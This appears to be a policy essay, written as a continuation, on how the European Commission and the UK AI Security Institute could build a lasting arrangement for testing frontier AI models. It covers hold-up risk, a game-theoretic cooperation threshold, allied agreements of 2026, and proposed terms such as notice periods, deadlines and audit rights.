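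Model testing is much less settled than these older fields. European and American factory inspectors use essentially the same standards, and aviation engineers have detailed codes specifying what an aircraft must withstand. Governments have not agreed on what score makes a model too dangerous to sell, and a model's score can change with the computing budget. The international network's guidance is a start, but following it doesn't show that a test measures the right thing.

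The medicines agreement handles this best because it separates facts from decisions. The Commission could accept UK AISI's finding that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, along with the transcripts and settings, and decide for itself whether that was too dangerous. It could accept most reports of successful attacks after reading the transcripts, and repeat a sample of the failed attempts.

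A government relying on UK AISI's tests would also have to reassess the institute more often than civil regulators reassess foreign inspectorates. An inspectorate that was competent in 2020 probably still knows how to inspect a factory, but a model-testing team can fall behind within a year if it lacks computing power or methods for testing new kinds of agents. An audit every five or six years would be far too rare, so a yearly one, with an extra check whenever the institute changed its main methods, would be more sensible.

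## What keeps partners in an arrangement and what makes them leave

Once the Commission starts relying on UK AISI's tests, each side has something the other needs. The Commission could withhold the next model, and Britain could refuse to test it. Neither threat matters much at first, because both sides are used to managing without each other. The threats become serious as the two sides adapt to each other, and they may avoid adapting at all because they fear this.

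### The hold-up problem

Economists call this the hold-up problem. A parts maker that could work for any carmaker might buy a machine that makes a component for one particular car. The machine is then worth little to anyone but that car's manufacturer, which can demand a lower price and will probably get it. Much of the damage happens without anyone making a threat, because a parts maker that sees this coming may never buy the machine, even though both companies would have profited from it.

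Each side's exposure depends on how much it spends on things that are useful only in the partnership. If the Commission left, UK AISI's general cyber tests would keep their value because the institute could use them on other models. A secure connection to Brussels and staff hired for AI Act cases would be worth much less. The Commission is exposed mainly by the testing capacity it doesn't build. If it relied on Britain for all biological testing for three years, it would have no biology team of its own when Britain asked for a concession, perhaps on something unrelated to AI.

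Britain can also lose its testing skill faster than the Commission can lose its power to demand a model, because the skill leaves with the staff, while the power lasts until EU legislators change the AI Act. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has worked with both the British government and the EU, recalls several British officials who gave two weeks' notice or less and then took jobs at OpenAI. Such departures could deprive the Commission of British testing even if Britain never decided to withhold it.

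### When cooperation pays

A simple model from game theory shows when two partners have reason to keep their promises. Treat each model they test together as one round. In every round, a partner can keep to the terms or cheat. Britain might pass a newly found software flaw to its intelligence agencies against the terms, and the Commission might copy secret test methods. The cheat gains once, and the other side then ends the arrangement for good. Four numbers describe a partner's position:

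- C is its payoff per round from cooperating.
- D is its payoff in the round in which it cheats.
- P is its payoff per round after the break.
- d is the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1.

A partner that always cooperates gets C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A partner that cheats now gets D once and P in every later round, or D + dP/(1 − d) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

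d ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With the illustrative values C = 3, D = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the Commission builds its own testing team, raising its payoff after a break to P = 2, the threshold rises to 2/3, or about 0.67.

A Commission with d = 0.6 would cooperate when P is 1 but cheat when P is 2. Cooperating is worth 7.5 to it in both cases, while cheating is worth 6.5 in the first and 8 in the second. If P reached 3, the Commission would do as well alone as with Britain, and no amount of patience would keep it cooperating.

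But new staff can also make cooperation more valuable. Engineers in Brussels who can read British transcripts would catch mistakes and help the Commission act on the results. If C rose to 4 while P rose to 2, the threshold would fall to 1/3, below where it started. EU hiring thus gives the Commission a reason to stay if the new staff check and use British tests, but makes it easier to leave if they duplicate those tests.

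### What the model leaves out

The condition has to hold for each partner separately, and the partners are unequal. The Commission would depend on Britain for skills the Commission lacks. Britain already gets many models directly from developers, so the Commission would mostly offer it deeper access to models on sale in Europe. This access is worth more to Britain when its voluntary access is in trouble, as it was in September 2026, and less when relations with Washington are good.

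Governments also change. Suppose British ministers put a weight of 0.9 on the next round but think there is a 30% chance that a new government will end the arrangement before then. Their effective d is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is enough to sustain cooperation in the first example but not the second. A new government may also value the arrangement differently from the one that signed it.

The model leaves out the developer, which can end a round by refusing access even if both governments have cooperated fully. It also leaves out the US government, which can order the developer to refuse. Over time, such refusals would make cooperation less valuable to both partners.

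It also assumes that each side knows when the other has cheated. In practice, a late report might mean that Britain is bargaining or that three testers have resigned. If partners left at the first suspicious delay, the arrangement would not last long, so they usually complain or hold something back first. This prevents needless breaks but reduces the penalty for small breaches.

Nobody has measured these payoffs for model testing. Even when the condition holds, it does not guarantee cooperation, because two partners who each expect the other to cheat have no reason to start cooperating.

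### What allies are sharing in 2026

The main allied plans and agreements of 2026 mostly cover information sharing. None of them extends one government's access to a model to another government's testers.

| Plan or agreement | Status | Access to models | Testing skill | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU hiring and testing platform | Under way | Not shared | The EU builds its own | Not the purpose |
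| Hungary's safety team | Proposed in October | For EU experts | Pooled within the EU | Risk assessments |
| Britain and Australia | Signed in May | Not mentioned | Possible staff exchanges | Shared |
| Britain and Canada | Announced in October | Not mentioned | Possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests | Shared |
| International network's guidance | Published in July | Not covered | Basic methods only | Shared |
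| Manchester Compact | Proposed in November | Not specified | Britain offers UK AISI's help | Risks and incidents |

The EU is trying to depend less on others. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told European Newsroom in October that proper testing needs highly skilled people, experience and time. She also said the EU must avoid depending on one company or one non-EU country for critical technology. Because Britain is outside the EU, the EU would have to explain how a large testing contract with UK AISI fits that aim. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks want the Commission to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit.

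So far, the EU's own testing has not made the EU much more independent. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre runs these models on its own secure computers, without special access from the developers. The tests are part of a study that also covers American and European systems, but a Commission official said that safety and security were not its main focus. The centre and ENISA are also building the EU's planned testing platform, where organisations in fields such as health care and finance will be able to try out AI tools on simulated networks. Testers might be able to reuse those networks to see whether a model can attack them, but that isn't the platform's stated purpose.

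Hungary would go much further. Its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wants a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could join developers as they build and test a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the model if it is dangerous. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the idea comes from an informal discussion paper and that Tanács considers companies' voluntary promises insufficient. The team would give the EU access to models before release, which its present law probably doesn't provide. But the team would need the developer's consent or a new law to work with American laboratories, and the US government could still bar the foreign experts. If the plan worked, the EU would have both access and skill, and much less reason to stay with a British partner.

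Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada require much less of either side and mainly involve sharing information and testing practice. The Australian one includes tracking how frontier AI could help both cyber-attackers and defenders, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Canadian one adds Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports and work on compatible security standards that each country could recognise, according to the Cabinet Office. Both should be easy to sustain because neither partner has to give up a capability or reveal a developer's secrets. For the same reason, they provide little evidence of how the partners would behave if one depended on the other for its tests.

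NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the international network of institutes, covers automated tests, in which software, often another model, grades the answers. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring rules for every model but allows different prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do. Evaluators should record each change to the prompts and check the automated grader against human judgements on a sample. The guidance does not cover the skills an ally would find hardest to replace: building tests, attacking a model's safeguards, testing agents and interpreting the results. AISI says the network plans to turn to agents next.

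A small scoring choice can start a dispute between partners. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes when it measured what the model could do. This assumes the model could do any task it refused, which is cautious and defensible. But if a model completed 20 of 100 tasks and refused another 30, an institute that counted refusals as successes would report a score of 50%, while one that didn't would report 20%. The Commission and UK AISI should agree on such rules before a test, because otherwise either could mistake an honest difference in scoring for bad faith.

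Shared tools make partners easier to replace. Several other national institutes, including one in the United States, already use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If UK AISI withdrew, another institute that knew Inspect could take over the unclassified tests more quickly. This weakens Britain's bargaining position but also makes it safer for an ally to rely on Britain.

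The Manchester Compact is British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for the country's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four aims are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham also said he was opening UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is the clearest British offer of skill so far, but it leaves open who would obtain the models. The government has added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without saying how much is for testing. If many countries accept the offer, UK AISI could run short of people, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn against overstretching its technical staff.

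A stronger arrangement has political support. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked for international collaboration on testing a few days earlier (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain's G20 plan needs the support of the United States and China, and Uuk reports that Virkkunen acknowledged American opposition to international rules. Two or three allies could agree on a testing arrangement much sooner than the G20.

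### Rewards from outside the arrangement

A partner may also stay because it would lose something else by leaving. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with certified AI oversight should be able to import the most advanced AI chips. In the game above, losing access to the chips would lower P, a partner's payoff after a break. If P fell from 1 to 0, the threshold would drop from 0.5 to 0.4.

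The United States is best placed to offer chips as a reward, because American companies design most of the leading ones. But it could then threaten to withhold them in an unrelated dispute, leaving its allies with a larger hold-up problem than the one they had escaped. Britain and the EU could offer each other smaller rewards, such as computing time or research money, which would be weaker incentives but also less dangerous.

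### Terms that could make an arrangement last

A long notice period reduces the pressure that either side can apply by threatening to leave. A year would be reasonable for a British–EU arrangement. It covers about three generations of frontier models and would give the Commission time to hire or find another tester. During that year, Britain should have to finish tests already under way and accept a minimum number of new ones.

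A notice period has the drawback of tying an injured partner to one that has cheated. Either side should therefore be able to suspend the work without notice after a leak or a serious accident, provided it gives written reasons.

A fixed end date creates a different problem. On the last test, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so each may expect the other to cheat. If both expect that, they have little to protect on the second-last test either, and so on back to the first. A rolling agreement would be better, with the partners extending it each year so that three years always remained. If one of them refused to extend it, the remaining time would serve as notice, and the partners could keep their most secret methods out of the last few tests.

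Delay is the easiest way to apply pressure, because it is hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for each step that needs the other side's answer. For example, Britain might have five working days to accept or decline a test and ten to comment on the Commission's proposed description of the results. If Britain missed the first deadline, the Commission could go to another tester, and if it missed the second, the Commission could publish the unclassified part of its description.

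The partners should also review the whole bargain once a year. The Commission's team will probably grow, and terms that suited it in 2027 may look poor by 2029. Renegotiating the division of work would be better than waiting until one side prefers to leave.

A second institute would protect the Commission if Britain withdrew or lost its best testers. The French institute, INESIA, is a natural candidate because it is in the EU and already belongs to the international network. It would not need to match UK AISI. INESIA has advised evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and look deeper only where they find something. It could follow that advice for every model and run one full evaluation a year to stay in practice.

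Britain might reasonably object that it would be training its own replacement. The Commission could respond by guaranteeing Britain a minimum amount of paid work. The Commission would still lose some of the savings from specialisation, but that is worth it to avoid having to accept whatever terms Britain offers.

**Audit rights.** The threat of ending the arrangement deters cheating only if the other side finds out, and quick detection can matter as much as a severe penalty. In the first numerical example, the threshold of 0.5 assumes that the partner notices cheating after one round. If the cheater could collect D for three rounds before being caught, the condition would become d³ ≥ 0.5, and the threshold would rise to about 0.79.

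The Commission should be able to audit who in London used the model, what they copied and whether they deleted it on time. Britain should be able to check who in Brussels read its report and whether they used it for an agreed purpose. Access logs would show most of this without revealing secret test questions. If the logs are classified, a cleared inspector acceptable to both sides could read them.

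**Rules for ending the arrangement.** Even a friendly separation can give one side power over the other. If UK AISI holds the only full transcripts in a case against a developer, it could demand major concessions before handing them over. The Commission should receive a complete copy after each test, with any classified parts stored where neither side can destroy them alone. British testers should remain available to explain their work until the case ends, and both sides should remain bound by secrecy afterwards.

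The agreement should also say what happens when neither partner is at fault. If a developer withdraws a model or the US government blocks access to it, the Commission cannot supply it but has not broken its promise to Britain. The two sides should pause that test, share the costs already incurred and keep the rest of the arrangement running. Otherwise, a government that wanted to divide them would only have to interrupt access and let them blame each other.
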